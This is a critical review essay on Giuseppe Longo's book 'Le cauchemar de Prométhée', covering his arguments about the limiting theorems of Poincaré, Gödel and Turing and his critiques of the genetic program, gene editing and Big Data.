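# Giuseppe Longo's "Le cauchemar de Prométhée": the limits of science and the digital

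## The book, its author and its reception

*Le cauchemar de Prométhée. Les sciences et leurs limites* (2023), or "Prometheus's Nightmare: The Sciences and Their Limits", is a book by Giuseppe Longo, a mathematician and epistemologist (a philosopher of scientific knowledge) at the École normale supérieure in Paris. The book is about mathematical proofs that certain things cannot be predicted, deduced or computed. Longo counts these proofs among the most fertile achievements of science. He contrasts them with a belief he finds throughout contemporary research and technology, that everything in nature and thought is information and that whoever holds the code can reprogram it. He traces this belief through the foundations of mathematics, molecular biology, Big Data (the search for regularities in very large data sets) and artificial intelligence.

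Longo spent the first half of his career developing the theory of computation, whose reach he now wants to limit. He studied mathematics at Pisa and taught there, with interruptions, between 1971 and 1990, moving from applied mathematics to logic to computer science. He then went to Paris as a research director of the CNRS, the French national research organisation. His main subject, as he describes it in *Giuseppe LONGO, short CV*, was the "logical base" of functional programming languages, in which a program is a function applied to data. These languages derive from the lambda-calculus, a notation that the logician Alonzo Church devised in the early 1930s. Many of the older papers in *Selected publications by Giuseppe Longo, after 1990* concern types, the labels a language uses to stop code from receiving the wrong kind of data. Longo also founded the journal *Mathematical Structures in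 Computer Science* and ran it for 25 years.

Longo moved towards biology over about a decade. A French government grant on geometry and cognition (1999–2002) led to a research team at the École normale on questions shared by mathematics, physics and biology. He then wrote books with the physicist Francis Bailly and with the theoretical biologist Maël Montévil. From 2013 to 2019 he was an adjunct professor at the medical school of Tufts University in Boston, where his co-authors Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein worked on cancer. According to a biographical note in the online journal Philosophy World Democracy, his current project is to find alternatives to the governance of people and nature by algorithms.

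Longo attacks *le numérique* ("the digital"), by which he means computing, networks and data, and the practices people build on them. He says in the introduction that he helped to make it, calls the sciences of information processing very beautiful, and complains that they now carry an ideology of control. His record gives him real authority on what computation is, but less on tumours or neural networks. By his own account, his Tufts colleagues' approach to cancer met harsh criticism for two decades.

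### The myth in the title

Prometheus stole fire from the gods and gave it to humans, which the cover text calls a "technology transfer". It describes Zeus's punishment as "algorithmic", repeating identically to infinity. In the familiar version, an eagle eats Prometheus's liver every day and the liver grows back every night. An algorithm is a finite list of exact rules that a machine can follow step by step, and a machine that runs it twice on the same input goes through the same steps both times. The punishment therefore gives Prometheus, whose name means "the foreseeing", a future in which nothing new happens.

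Longo has used the same organ to make the opposite point, that living things do not repeat themselves. In *Interview with Giuseppe Longo by Paolo Bartolini*, he remarks that about half the cells of a liver have a "wrong" number of chromosomes or various mutations, and that this variety helps the organ survive poisons that nothing could have prepared it for.

The question on the cover comes from the myth: up to what point can we transform nature without knowing the consequences of our actions on it? The answer printed there is that science responds to an ever more invasive "techno-science" by giving itself limits. "Limits" has two senses here: a theorem may establish that nobody can compute a certain thing, or there may be a reason to leave something alone. The first does not imply the second without a further premise about the danger of acting without knowing the consequences. Longo supplied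 one in a 2023 text on genetically modified organisms, which the European Network of Scientists for Social and Environmental Responsibility (ENSSER) lists on the same page as its *Interview on book "The Organism Is a Theory"*. He proposes a "scientific precautionary principle": one may not act on nature on the basis of principles that are manifestly false. This connects the two senses, but it requires showing, field by field, that the principles in question are false.

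### Two theses

One of the introduction's two main claims is that a sense of limits is the source of invention. Longo's evidence is a series of negative results, which are proofs that something cannot be done. Henri Poincaré used the phrase "negative result" for his own 1892 result on the limits of prediction, and Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing added theirs, on deduction and computation, in the 1930s. In computing, negative results led to invention because proving them required an exact definition of "method". One can show that a function is computable by writing down a method, but to show that no method exists, one has to reason about all possible methods. The logicians of the 1930s wrote such definitions to prove impossibility, and the definitions became the groundwork of programming.

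This is sound history, though narrower than the slogan. People had followed algorithms since antiquity, as Longo grants in *Matematica e Senso. Per non divenir macchine*, his presentation of an Italian sister volume. Charles Babbage also designed a programmable calculating machine a century before Turing, with no impossibility theorem to prompt him. The negative results forced mathematicians to develop the general concept of computation.

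Longo's other claim is about what he calls the great contemporary myth, "tout est information, tout est programme" (everything is information, everything is program). He traces it from the foundations of mathematics early in the twentieth century to the first artificial intelligence and to a biology centred on the genetic program, the idea that DNA holds coded instructions that determine the organism. On the biology, he cites François Jacob, a biologist who compared heredity to alphabetic writing in 1965. He thinks the myth persists in the newer artificial intelligence, which learns from data. He also thinks the wish to control organisms by programming them continues in a growing practice of controlling what people think and do. He puts the political side more sharply in *Information, science and democracy* (2020), where he argues that people are expected to follow the mechanical rule or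 the single optimal path when they could be inventing new forms of common life.

This second thesis is much harder to test than the first because it is a diagnosis of a mentality. Few scientists would endorse the sentence "everything is program" without qualification, though Longo can quote eminent people who say similar things. Finding out whether such phrases influenced research or were only rhetoric requires studying the history of each field.

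### Signs, rules and what carries them

The myth is based on a real discovery about signs. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of deduction that one can apply to strings of signs without knowing what the signs mean. David Hilbert, who made this the programme for the foundations of mathematics, liked to say that in every statement of geometry one must be able to replace "point, line, plane" with "table, chair, mug". If the deductions still work after this substitution, they don't depend on what the words mean. Longo (2019), in *Information at the Threshold of Interpretation*, quotes the remark from Hilbert's student Hermann Weyl.

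Signs of this sort are discrete, meaning that they have separate values, such as letters or digits, that one can read and copy exactly. A length or a temperature is continuous, meaning that it varies without gaps. Every measurement of it is approximate, so two states that give the same reading may differ. Longo (2021) adopts the mathematician René Thom's description of this divide as the fundamental aporia (an impasse that no argument removes) of mathematics. In *Quantifying the World and Its Webs*, Longo (2019) points out that Turing's own work also contains this divide, since the theory of computation is discrete and Turing's later theory of how biological forms arise is continuous.

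"Information" in the rigorous sense belongs to the discrete side, and Longo and Bartolini distinguish two theories of it. Turing's 1936 theory deals with processing. His imaginary machine has a tape divided into squares and a head that reads one square at a time, writes a sign and moves left or right, according to a finite table of rules. Claude Shannon's 1948 theory deals with transmission, including how many signs it takes to send a message and how reliably it arrives. Shannon measured the information in a source as the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all its signs, where *p* is the probability of each sign. A fair coin gives exactly one bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives about 0.47, because the receiver can usually guess the result.

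Neither Turing's theory of computation nor Shannon's theory of information refers to matter. Turing's table mentions signs and moves, so any device that can hold distinguishable signs and follow the table will work. Students in Manchester built a working Turing machine out of Lego for the centenary of his birth in 2012. Shannon's formula contains only probabilities, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit whether it is sent by wire, drum or smoke. The choice of code hardly matters either, since a number with a thousand decimal digits can be rewritten in about 3,322 binary digits without loss. Longo calls this independence a fantastic theoretical and practical feat, and it lets engineers treat software separately from hardware. He objects to those he calls "the mystics", who mistake a property of two mathematical theories for a property of the world and then apply it to cells. He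 says nobody has managed to separate a cell's supposed program from its chemistry.

Both theories also deliberately leave out meaning. For Longo, meaning (*sens*) is the significance that things have for a living body that acts in space and has a history. His simplest example in the 2019 article is a moving amoeba, to which a collision matters because it helps or hinders the amoeba in getting where it was going. Nothing matters to a bit in this way. In ordinary speech, "information" covers both the bit and the collision, and Longo thinks that much bad theory comes from switching between the two senses.

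### How the book is made

The book has 392 pages in seven chapters, with an open letter to Turing as an appendix. It grew out of seven articles that Longo wrote in French and English over the preceding decade. The philosopher Andrea Cavazzini reworked four of them, which were originally more technical, into the first five chapters, for readers who have some background but are not specialists. Chapters 6 and 7 and the letter stay closer to the original articles. Longo describes the exposition as a spiral, since it returns to the same few theorems several times, in more depth each time. Because the book draws on earlier articles, Longo wrote most of the material before chatbots drew wide public attention, and the discussion of artificial intelligence in chapter 3 is limited to Big Data and image recognition.

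The chapters are roughly historical at first, then polemical, then mathematical. Chapter 1 covers geometry, physics and money. Chapter 2 criticises scientism, the habit of extending scientific tools to everything. Chapters 3 and 4 deal with Big Data, artificial intelligence and the genetic program, and chapter 5 covers the limiting theorems. The last two chapters return to information, meaning and rigour in mathematics.

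The philosopher Jean Lassègue, a long-standing collaborator of Longo's, wrote the preface. The two have published together on Turing and on the writing of laws, revised the French version of the letter to Turing, and later wrote *L'empire numérique* (2025). Alain Supiot, a jurist who specialises in labour law, wrote the postface. He and Longo had debated the digital revolution at a Collège de France conference on work in the twenty-first century, and chapter 3 of the book ends with a section on the meaning of work.

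The clearest example of what Longo means by mathematics as a human construction is the one that opens chapter 1, Euclid's definition of a line as a length without thickness. He had already used it in a lecture, *Les conséquences de la philosophie*, and the chapter keeps most of that lecture's section headings. Nobody has ever seen such a line. Saint Augustine observed that even the threads of a spider's web are thick, and concluded that God must have written the idea into our memory. Longo looks for a human origin. The painters of Lascaux drew bison using only outlines, though a real bison has no outline, only a place where its body ends. If one imagines the painted stroke getting thinner and thinner, the limit is Euclid's line, a pure edge that exists in language and gesture and still lets one calculate the area of a field. Galileo's principle of inertia is a similar leap, since no body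 moves in a straight line for ever with no force acting on it.

The reconstruction is attractive but largely conjectural. Many thousands of years separate Lascaux from Euclid, with no document connecting them. A Platonist, who holds that mathematical objects exist independently of us, could also accept every step as an account of how people came to notice lines. Longo answers that asking whether the line "exists" overlooks the act that made it. He does not think this act is arbitrary, because the world resists some constructions and allows others. He also admits that the brain's tendency to impose edges on objects makes the concept of a line possible but does not contain it.

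Chapter 6, or at least the 2019 article on which it draws, has a parallel case. To add up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, one can write them in a row and then write them again in reverse underneath. Each of the *n* columns sums to *n* + 1, and each number has been counted twice, so the total is *n*(*n* + 1)/2. A computer can easily verify this formula, but someone first had to reverse the row. Longo argues that the rules of arithmetic did not dictate this step, which came from seeing an order in space. The example clearly separates finding the formula from checking it, but it does not show that no procedure could find it, which would take a different kind of argument.

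### Reception

The physicist Étienne Klein presented the book in four minutes on France Culture, the French public radio station for culture. The station also broadcast a 58-minute interview with Longo, "Quelles sont les limites de la connaissance ?" ("What are the limits of knowledge?"). Longo lists both on his CV. In March 2024 the Italian journal *Segni e comprensione* published a piece on the book, *Giuseppe Longo, Le cauchemar de Prométhée*. In March 2026 Lucas Wirl posted a video interview, *Le numérique à l'épreuve du vivant, avec Giuseppe Longo* ("The digital put to the test of the living"), on the website of ENSSER, a network friendly to Longo. He links to it from his CV, and it has carried notices of many of his texts.

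Adam Nocek, another ally and Longo's co-author on *The Organism Is a Theory* (2026), writes that in their conversations rigorously developed theories "mingle freely with hypotheses and intuitions that demand further investigation". Nocek means this as praise, and it is also useful to keep in mind when reading the Prometheus book, whose introduction moves within a few pages from Poincaré's theorem to the government of human beings by algorithms.

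## What Longo draws from Poincaré, Gödel and Turing

Longo argues that a sense of limits leads to invention, and his main examples are Henri Poincaré, Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Each showed that a major hope could not be fulfilled, and his result led to a new field.

### Laplace's hope and Poincaré's three bodies

Pierre-Simon Laplace hoped to deduce every astronomical fact from the equations of motion. Newton's law of gravitation fixes how strongly any two bodies attract each other, so for *n* bodies it yields 3*n* equations, one per body for each dimension of space. Anyone who knows the bodies' current positions and velocities should be able to calculate their positions at any later time. In *Incompletezza* (2010), an Italian essay that follows much the same order as chapter 5 of the book, Longo points out that Laplace treated dice with probabilities and knew that a ball balanced on a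 hilltop can roll either way after a push too slight to notice. But Laplace took such cases to be rare, and he expected mathematics to prove the solar system stable. He had good reason for confidence, since Alexis Clairaut had predicted the 1759 return of Halley's comet to within about a month.

Newton could solve the equations for the Sun and one planet, which moves in an ellipse. With a second planet, that solution is no longer exact, because the planets also attract each other and the small pulls add up over centuries. Newton thought that God occasionally restored order. Poincaré took up the three-body case for a prize competition in the late 1880s, found a serious error in his own winning memoir, and while repairing it discovered what mathematicians now call chaos. He represented each state of the system as a point in a space whose coordinates are the positions and momenta of the bodies.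 Some curves in this space lead towards an unstable periodic motion and others away from it. Poincaré showed that these curves can cross infinitely often, in a mesh so tangled that he did not try to draw it. Two states too close for any instrument to tell apart can therefore develop very differently.

Poincaré established that exact laws do not guarantee prediction, even for three bodies, but Longo overstates this result when he writes that Poincaré proved the three-body problem insoluble. In 1912 Karl Sundman published an infinite series that solves it for almost every starting state, though the series converges too slowly for astronomers to use. From 1954 onwards, Andrei Kolmogorov, Vladimir Arnold and Jürgen Moser proved that most regular motions survive if the disturbance is small enough.

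A one-line rule shows why. It replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*), then does the same to the result, and so on. The rule involves no chance. If one writes *x* as sin²(πθ), the new value is 4 sin²(πθ) cos²(πθ), which equals sin²(2πθ), so each step doubles θ and any error in it. An error of 10⁻¹⁵, close to the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic, grows about a thousandfold every ten steps (2¹⁰ = 1,024). It reaches about 10⁻³ after forty steps. After about 50, it is as large as the whole range of *x*, and the forecast is worthless. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten steps.

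Mathematicians responded by studying the shape of all the trajectories together and their long-run averages, instead of following one trajectory. This work became the geometry of dynamical systems. Under the rule above, the trajectory from almost every starting value spends one third of its steps below *x* = 1/4 in the long run, though nobody can predict far ahead which steps those will be.

Longo also cites the astronomer Jacques Laskar, who calculated that the solar system is chaotic and that forecasts for the planets fail after tens of millions of years. Longo offers a bet on whether the Earth will still orbit the Sun in 100 million years and thinks the answer is about as unpredictable as the throw of a die, which I don't think is even roughly right.

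Nobody can calculate where on its orbit the Earth will be by then, but it will almost certainly still be orbiting the Sun. In 2009, Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau simulated 2,501 possible futures over five billion years, and even Mercury's orbit became dangerously stretched in only about 1 per cent of them.

Longo (2005), in *Savoir critique et savoir positif*, says the new field took more than 70 years to develop, apart from work by Jacques Hadamard and a few isolated Russians. He thinks scientists first had to absorb the philosophical shock. As late as 1986, James Lighthill, president of the international association for mechanics, apologised on behalf of his colleagues for having misunderstood the matter. Longo notes that he learned mechanics before this apology. Another, more mundane explanation is that until the 1950s hardly anyone had a machine that could calculate thousands of steps.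 Edward Lorenz had one, which allowed him to discover by accident in 1961 that weather models are sensitive to initial conditions.

### Hilbert's programme and Gödel's theorem

David Hilbert had a similar hope for mathematics. He wanted axioms and rules that would settle every statement of arithmetic by manipulating signs, and an elementary proof that the rules never lead to a contradiction. Gödel's first theorem (1931), in the sharper form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, applies to any formal system that is consistent, has axioms and proofs that a machine can check, and includes the basic laws of adding and multiplying whole numbers. Every such system contains a statement that it can neither prove nor refute.

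Some formal systems do not meet the conditions of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. One is arithmetic with addition alone, which Perrot (2026) lists among his examples of formal systems in *Théorèmes d'incomplétude de Gödel*. It is complete, and a machine can decide every statement in it. The same is true of Alfred Tarski's version of elementary Euclidean geometry, even though it deals with continuous lines.

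Gödel gave every formula a number. Longo (1999), in *L'intelligence mathématique, l'infini et les machines*, illustrates this with the formula *x* + 4 = 1 + *x* + 3. Suppose its number is 76. Replacing *x* with 76 turns the formula into a statement about the number 76, and so about the formula's own number. With much more work, Gödel built a sentence G that is true exactly when G has no proof in the system. If the system proved G, it could check that proof by calculation and so also prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, and it can neither prove nor refute Rosser's variant of the sentence. Such a system also cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

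Modern mathematical logic grew out of this work. Longo (2005) notes that Poincaré's methods already showed how to continue past the limit he had found, whereas Gödel's theorem gave no indication of how to prove what was unprovable in the system. Such proofs began with Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof that arithmetic is consistent. Longo also says that Gödel disbelieved Hilbert from the start. But Gödel later said he had been trying to advance Hilbert's programme when he found the theorem, so in this case the critical attitude may have come after the result.

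### Turing and the halting problem

Hilbert also wanted a mechanical method for deciding whether a formula follows from given axioms. Turing proved in 1936 that there is none. Textbooks usually present his argument through the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on given data, ever stops. Running the program does not settle the question, because a program that is still going after a billion steps may stop at the next one. The proof goes as follows:

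1. Suppose that a program H solves the problem. Given the text of any program *p* and any data *x*, H always stops and correctly answers whether *p* stops on *x*.
2. Use H to write another program, D. Given a text *p*, D asks H whether *p* stops when it receives its own text as data. If H answers yes, D goes into an endless loop. If H answers no, D stops.
3. D is a program, so it has a text, *d*. Run D on *d*.
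4. If D stops, H must have answered that it would not. If D runs for ever, H must have answered that it would stop. H is wrong in both cases.
5. So H cannot exist.

In his argument, Turing treats all possible methods as a collection of texts, applies a method to its own text and builds a new program out of an old one. This requires a precise definition of "method". Turing defined it through his machines, Alonzo Church through the lambda-calculus, and Gödel through a class of functions on whole numbers. Logicians proved that the three definitions describe the same class of functions, which Longo (2021), in *La secrète noirceur du lait*, calls a new and fundamental mathematical invariant. Turing also described the principle of the programmable computer, a universal machine that reads the description of any other machine and imitates it.

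Gödel's incompleteness result also follows from the unsolvability of the halting problem, by an argument that Perrot teaches. Suppose that a system with mechanically checkable proofs correctly settled every statement about halting. A machine could then search the proofs until it found one showing either that program *p* stops on input *x* or that it does not, which would solve the halting problem.

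Longo writes that because no general method can decide whether programs are correct, engineers developed partial methods, which greatly improved aircraft software. He adds that none of these methods can prove a program correct, which overstates the theorem. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but particular programs can be proved correct. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues have done this for a working compiler, a program that translates code for a machine to run.

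### Turing's machine and Turing's patterns

Longo draws parallels between Poincaré's limit on prediction and the halting problem, but recognises that they differ. Poincaré's limit depends on measurement, because the equations would determine the future of the three bodies if someone knew their state exactly. The halting problem remains insoluble even for someone who knows the program and the data exactly. In *Incompletezza*, Longo locates unpredictability at the point where measurement connects a mathematical system to a physical process.

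The book's appendix, the "Letter to Alan Turing", contrasts the discrete machine of 1936 with Turing's 1952 theory of biological form. As Longo stresses in *Laplace, Turing et la géométrie impossible du "jeu de l'imitation"* (2002), Turing saw the machine's behaviour as Laplacian. But he knew that nature is different, and remarked in 1950 that a tiny displacement of one electron might determine whether an avalanche kills a man a year later.

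Turing's 1952 theory relies on this kind of sensitivity. Two chemicals react and spread through a tissue at different speeds. Under certain conditions, an even mixture is unstable, and irregularities too small to see grow into stripes or spots. The position of each spot depends partly on the initial irregularities.

Longo points out that even the most chaotic simulation repeats itself exactly when restarted from the same numbers, which never happens in nature. He worries that people who study nature only on screens lose their feeling for this difference. He is right about exact repetition, but simulations are closer to nature than the contrast suggests. A programmer can take the starting noise from a physical source, so that no two runs match. Turing used the Manchester computer to explore his own equations, and simulations of them produce the right kinds of stripes and spots. For some chaotic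 systems, mathematicians have also proved that a computed path, even with rounding errors, stays close for a long time to a true path that starts from a slightly different point.

### Einstein's argument of 1935

*Incompletezza* also discusses a limit of quantum mechanics that Albert Einstein alleged in a 1935 paper with Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen. They considered two particles that have interacted and then moved apart. A physicist can measure either the position or the momentum of one particle and then predict the same property of the other with certainty. If measuring the first particle cannot instantly affect the second, the second must have had both properties all along. Quantum mechanics never assigns exact values to both, so they concluded that the theory is incomplete.

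In 1964 John Bell showed that any theory that fills this gap without influences at a distance must obey a certain inequality, and that quantum mechanics violates it. Alain Aspect's experiments in 1982, and many since, agreed with quantum mechanics. Hidden properties can still be added to the theory if influences at a distance are allowed, but Einstein rejected such influences. Physicists now use the correlations he found implausible in quantum cryptography and quantum computing. A mistaken claim about a limit thus proved about as fruitful as a theorem, probably because it was precise enough for Bell to test.

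### A theorem about trees

Gödel built his sentence G to be unprovable, and nobody would otherwise have cared about it. In *Reflections on Concrete Incompleteness* (2011), Longo discusses unprovable statements that mathematicians find interesting in their own right, including one about trees. A tree here is a finite branching diagram that grows from a root. It fits inside another tree if its branching pattern appears there, perhaps with some branches stretched. Joseph Kruskal proved in 1960 that in any infinite sequence of trees, some tree fits inside a later one.

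Harvey Friedman found a finite version of Kruskal's tree theorem. For every number *k* there is a number *n* such that, in any list of *n* trees whose *i*-th tree has at most *k* + *i* nodes, some tree fits inside a later one. For each particular *k*, a long enough search would confirm this. Friedman proved that Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers, cannot prove it for all *k* at once.

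Yet mathematicians know that it is true, and the proof takes only a few pages. If Friedman's statement failed for some *k*, there would be arbitrarily long "bad" lists, in which no tree fits inside a later one. Since there are only finitely many trees of each size, one could use these lists to build an infinite bad sequence, which Kruskal's theorem forbids. To prove Kruskal's theorem, one assumes that an infinite bad sequence exists and constructs a minimal one by choosing the smallest possible first tree, then the smallest second tree that can follow it in a bad sequence, and so on. Removing the roots of these trees leads, with some further work, to an even smaller bad sequence, which is a contradiction.

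Longo focuses on the step of picking the smallest. Every non-empty set of whole numbers has a smallest member, and in *The Cognitive Foundations of Mathematics* (2005) he grounds this judgment in the way people imagine the numbers, spaced out and in order. But no algorithm can determine what belongs to the sets in this proof, because membership depends on whether a suitable infinite sequence exists. Longo (1999) concludes that one must understand what the infinite means to get from one line of the proof to the next, and that arithmetic cannot encode this meaning. He traces the concept of infinity through centuries of practice, including theology and the vanishing point of Renaissance painting. In his view, mathematics is rigorous but is not mechanical deduction from given axioms.

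### What a machine can check

The obvious objection is that the proof can be carried out in a stronger system. Set theory, which has axioms about infinite sets, proves both Kruskal's theorem and Friedman's version. In 2013 Christian Sternagel published a proof of Kruskal's theorem that the proof assistant Isabelle had checked step by step, using only formal rules and no image of a row of numbers. Even Peano arithmetic can verify that set theory proves Friedman's statement, since checking a finite text is only a calculation, but it cannot conclude from this that the statement holds.

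Longo anticipated the objection in a note to the 1999 paper. He answers that a proof relying on such an uncomputable set leaves the domain of effective deduction. This answer fails because a proof about something uncomputable can itself be finite and easy to check, as the halting argument is. His better reply is that a stronger system is only as reliable as its axioms and cannot prove its own consistency either, so one has to appeal to a still stronger system, without end. At some point people accept axioms for reasons other than derivation, and the order of the whole numbers is a plausible candidate for such a reason. So no fixed list of axioms of the kind Gödel considered contains all of mathematics, and justifying a new axiom takes more than deduction from the old ones. It does not follow that a machine could never propose a good axiom or find a deep proof, which is an empirical question.

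Longo rejects the best-known argument from Gödel against machines. John Lucas in 1961, and later Roger Penrose, argued that people can see the truth of a sentence G that a given consistent machine cannot prove, and concluded that human minds are not machines. The standard reply, which Longo also makes, is that people know G to be true only if they know the system to be consistent, and Peano arithmetic itself proves that if it is consistent, then G holds. The English version of his 1999 paper has the subtitle "beyond the Goedelitis", a term for treating Gödel's theorem as a glimpse of absolute truth. For him, "true but unprovable" always means unprovable in one system and provable by other means. He teases believers in absolute truths by asking whether God takes the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, to be true. Gödel constructed a universe of sets in which it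 holds, and Paul Cohen constructed one in which it fails.

In a 1951 lecture that *Realism and the Infinite* discusses, Gödel claimed only that either no finite rule can capture all the evident axioms of mathematics, in which case the mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. Longo comes close to choosing the first option when he writes that human language can handle signs, statements about signs and meaning all at once, and that a formal mechanism demonstrably cannot. The theorems do not demonstrate this, because people may be inconsistent, or their mathematical reasoning may follow some rule that they cannot recognise as sound.

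### Do limits produce knowledge?

Longo generalises from these cases in *On the Relevance of Negative Results*, where he argues that biology and the study of cognition need their own negative results. In the 2005 French version, he imagines a company that has commissioned Gödel to build a machine for proving every theorem of arithmetic and must then explain the outcome to its shareholders. He could also have cited Niels Abel's proof that no general formula in radicals solves equations of the fifth degree, which led, through Évariste Galois, to group theory, or Sadi Carnot's limit on the efficiency of heat engines, which led to thermodynamics.

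These examples are not a fair sample, though. In a footnote to *Incompletezza*, Longo explains that he counts negative results that opposed great projects of knowledge, and he admits that a clever double negation can make any theorem look negative. Results selected for their importance will turn out to have been important. His own writings also contain counterexamples. In 2005 he called evolution the only theory from within biology that compares with the great theories of physics, and Darwin did not start from an impossibility proof. In the 2021 talk he says that limiting results he considers mathematically minor helped to marginalise research on neural networks, which later became very effective at recognising images.

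The failed hopes also contributed to these advances. Urbain Le Verrier used the calculus of small disturbances, which Laplace had done much to develop, to predict where astronomers would find Neptune in 1846. Gödel could prove that formal systems have limits only because Hilbert and his school had made the idea of a formal system exact.

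## Two promises of control: the genetic program and Big Data

Longo disputes two promises of control. One is that people can control an organism by editing its DNA, because the DNA contains the program that runs it. The other is that people with enough data can predict and control events without understanding them. He argues against the first mainly with evidence from biology and against the second with theorems.

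### From Jacob's alphabet to gene editing

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, written A, C, G and T. By 1965 biologists knew how cells use much of it. Each group of three units in a gene stands for one amino acid, and the cell joins the amino acids into a protein. Jacob made his comparison with alphabetic writing that year, in his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, and said that ideograms, as in Chinese, would have surprised him less.

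Jacob's colleague Jacques Monod explained how a cell could read such a text reliably. In *Chance and Necessity* (1970), he argued that molecules recognise each other by exact fit, like a key and its lock, and compared the cell's chemistry to the yes-or-no logic of a computer.

Later, CRISPR gave biologists a convenient way to change the letters. A short strand of RNA guides a cutting protein to a matching stretch of DNA, and the cell repairs the cut, often altering the sequence. Jennifer Doudna shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for developing the technique. In *A Crack in Creation* (2017), she and Samuel Sternberg compare the genome to software and write of a power to control evolution, though they also want strict ethical limits on editing human embryos. Longo singles out their book in his introduction as an example of arrogance without limits. In his much warmer review, *Programming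 Evolution*, he praises their honesty and laboratory skill but objects to the theory behind the promises.

### Why DNA is not software

Software can run on any machine that follows its rules. Longo told Bartolini that he will accept the idea of a genetic program when biologists transfer one to DNA made of Lego and get a working cell.

Biologists have come closer to this than he suggests. In 2010 Craig Venter's team took a bacterial genome of about a million letters from a computer file, built the DNA chemically and put it into a cell of a related species. The cell's descendants had the characteristics of the species whose genome was in the file. This shows that a hard disk can store a DNA sequence without losing anything that matters, so the sequence is information in Shannon's sense. But Venter's team still needed a living cell to supply the membranes, proteins and energy, and nobody has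 grown an organism without one. Longo is right that DNA is not a program in Turing's sense.

He also argues that molecules do not fit together as exactly as Monod thought. He cites Michael Elowitz and colleagues, who showed this in 2002 with bacteria that carried two copies of the same genetic switch, one controlling a gene for a yellow fluorescent protein and the other a gene for a blue-green one. If cells carried out instructions exactly, the balance of the two colours would be the same in every bacterium. It varied from cell to cell because molecules meet by chance. The odds also depend on the surroundings. Longo mentions evidence that twisting or pressing on the packaged DNA in a cell changes which genes are active. He thinks the belief in exact fit led scientists to neglect industrial chemicals that fit hormone receptors only loosely but still disturb the body.

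Defenders of the word "program" can accept all this. Programs can use random numbers, and identical twins look alike despite the noise in their cells. In a careful 1999 defence, John Maynard Smith argued that temperature and genes both affect how an embryo develops, but natural selection has shaped only the genes for their effects, much as a programmer writes code for its effects. In *The Biological Consequences of the Computational World* (2017), Longo objects that Maynard Smith confuses Turing's kind of information with Shannon's, but this does not answer his argument about selection. The metaphor has also been useful. Jacob and Monod wrote of a "program" in their 1961 paper on how bacteria switch on the genes for digesting lactose, a discovery that Longo admires.

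Longo himself calls DNA a "constraint". It limits which proteins a cell can make, while the state of the cell and its surroundings affects which ones it makes and when.

### Cancer, crops and working therapies

Longo's main example of the harm done by the program idea is cancer research. The dominant theory is that cancer starts when mutations free a cell from the normal controls on its growth. Longo recalls the promises that came with this theory, including the US National Cancer Institute director's 2003 goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. His Tufts colleagues Soto and Sonnenschein think instead that cells multiply by default and cancer begins when a tissue no longer restrains them. In one of their experiments, cells from a mammary tumour behaved normally after the researchers placed them in healthy mammary tissue. Longo also cites a study of ageing, sun-exposed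 skin in which over a quarter of the cells carried cancer-causing mutations while the skin went on working.

These findings show that a mutation is often not enough to cause cancer. Longo goes further and treats most mutations as a consequence of the disease, noting that 99.9 per cent of those in tumours are "passengers" that do not drive tumour growth. But in the review he cites for this, Bert Vogelstein and colleagues (2013) also say that a typical tumour contains two to eight mutations that do. Longo's 2021 claim that no plausible gene-based cancer therapy exists was already wrong. Imatinib, a drug that blocks the product of one abnormal gene, had turned a deadly leukaemia into a condition that most patients live with for many years, and doctors had been treating other blood cancers with genetically modified immune cells since 2017.

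The two theories are also less opposed than Longo makes them out to be. In 2023 William Hill, Charles Swanton and colleagues found that fine particles in polluted air promote lung cancer by inflaming tissue in which some cells already carry a dangerous mutation, so both the mutation and the state of the tissue matter.

Longo's claim about crops is weaker. He told Bartolini that genetically modified plants damage the fungi on their roots and gradually turn humus into a sort of sterile sand. The claim about sterile sand has no good support, though there was some basis for worrying about the fungi. In a greenhouse study, Tanya Cheeke and colleagues (2012) found fewer of them on the roots of maize that makes its own insecticide, but when they then grew such maize in a field, they found no difference from ordinary maize. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies found no conclusive evidence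 that modified crops had caused environmental problems, though it warned that long-term effects are hard to assess. "Genetically modified" also covers plants with very different added traits, so a single effect on soil would be surprising.

Doctors now treat some patients with gene editing. In late 2023 British and American regulators approved Casgevy, a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease, in which faulty haemoglobin deforms red blood cells and causes attacks of severe pain. Doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells and disable a stretch of DNA that helps shut down fetal haemoglobin after birth. The edited cells then make fetal haemoglobin again, which keeps the red cells from deforming. In the main trial, 29 of 31 patients had no severe pain attacks for at least a year. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with an editing drug they had designed for his rare mutation.

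Longo had hoped for exactly this use, in rare diseases caused by a single gene. His warnings about precision also had some basis, since he cites work showing that a CRISPR cut can shatter and rearrange a whole chromosome even when it lands in the right place. But doctors could make Casgevy work by knowing what one stretch of DNA does in one kind of cell, without a complete theory of the organism. Longo's criticism still applies to the much larger claim that editing lets people steer whole organisms, or evolution, at will. Most traits depend on many genes with small effects, and on the environment.

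### Anderson's claim and the answer to it

Longo writes that when tumour DNA turned out to be extremely varied, many cancer researchers decided to collect all the data they could and let computers look for patterns. He traces this attitude to "The End of Theory", an essay that Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, published in June 2008. Anderson argued that scientists with enough data no longer need hypotheses or models of causes, because "correlation is enough". Google could translate languages without understanding them, he wrote, and science could work the same way. He also credited Google's research director, Peter Norvig, with the remark that one can increasingly succeed without models. Norvig denied having said this and called the statement silly.

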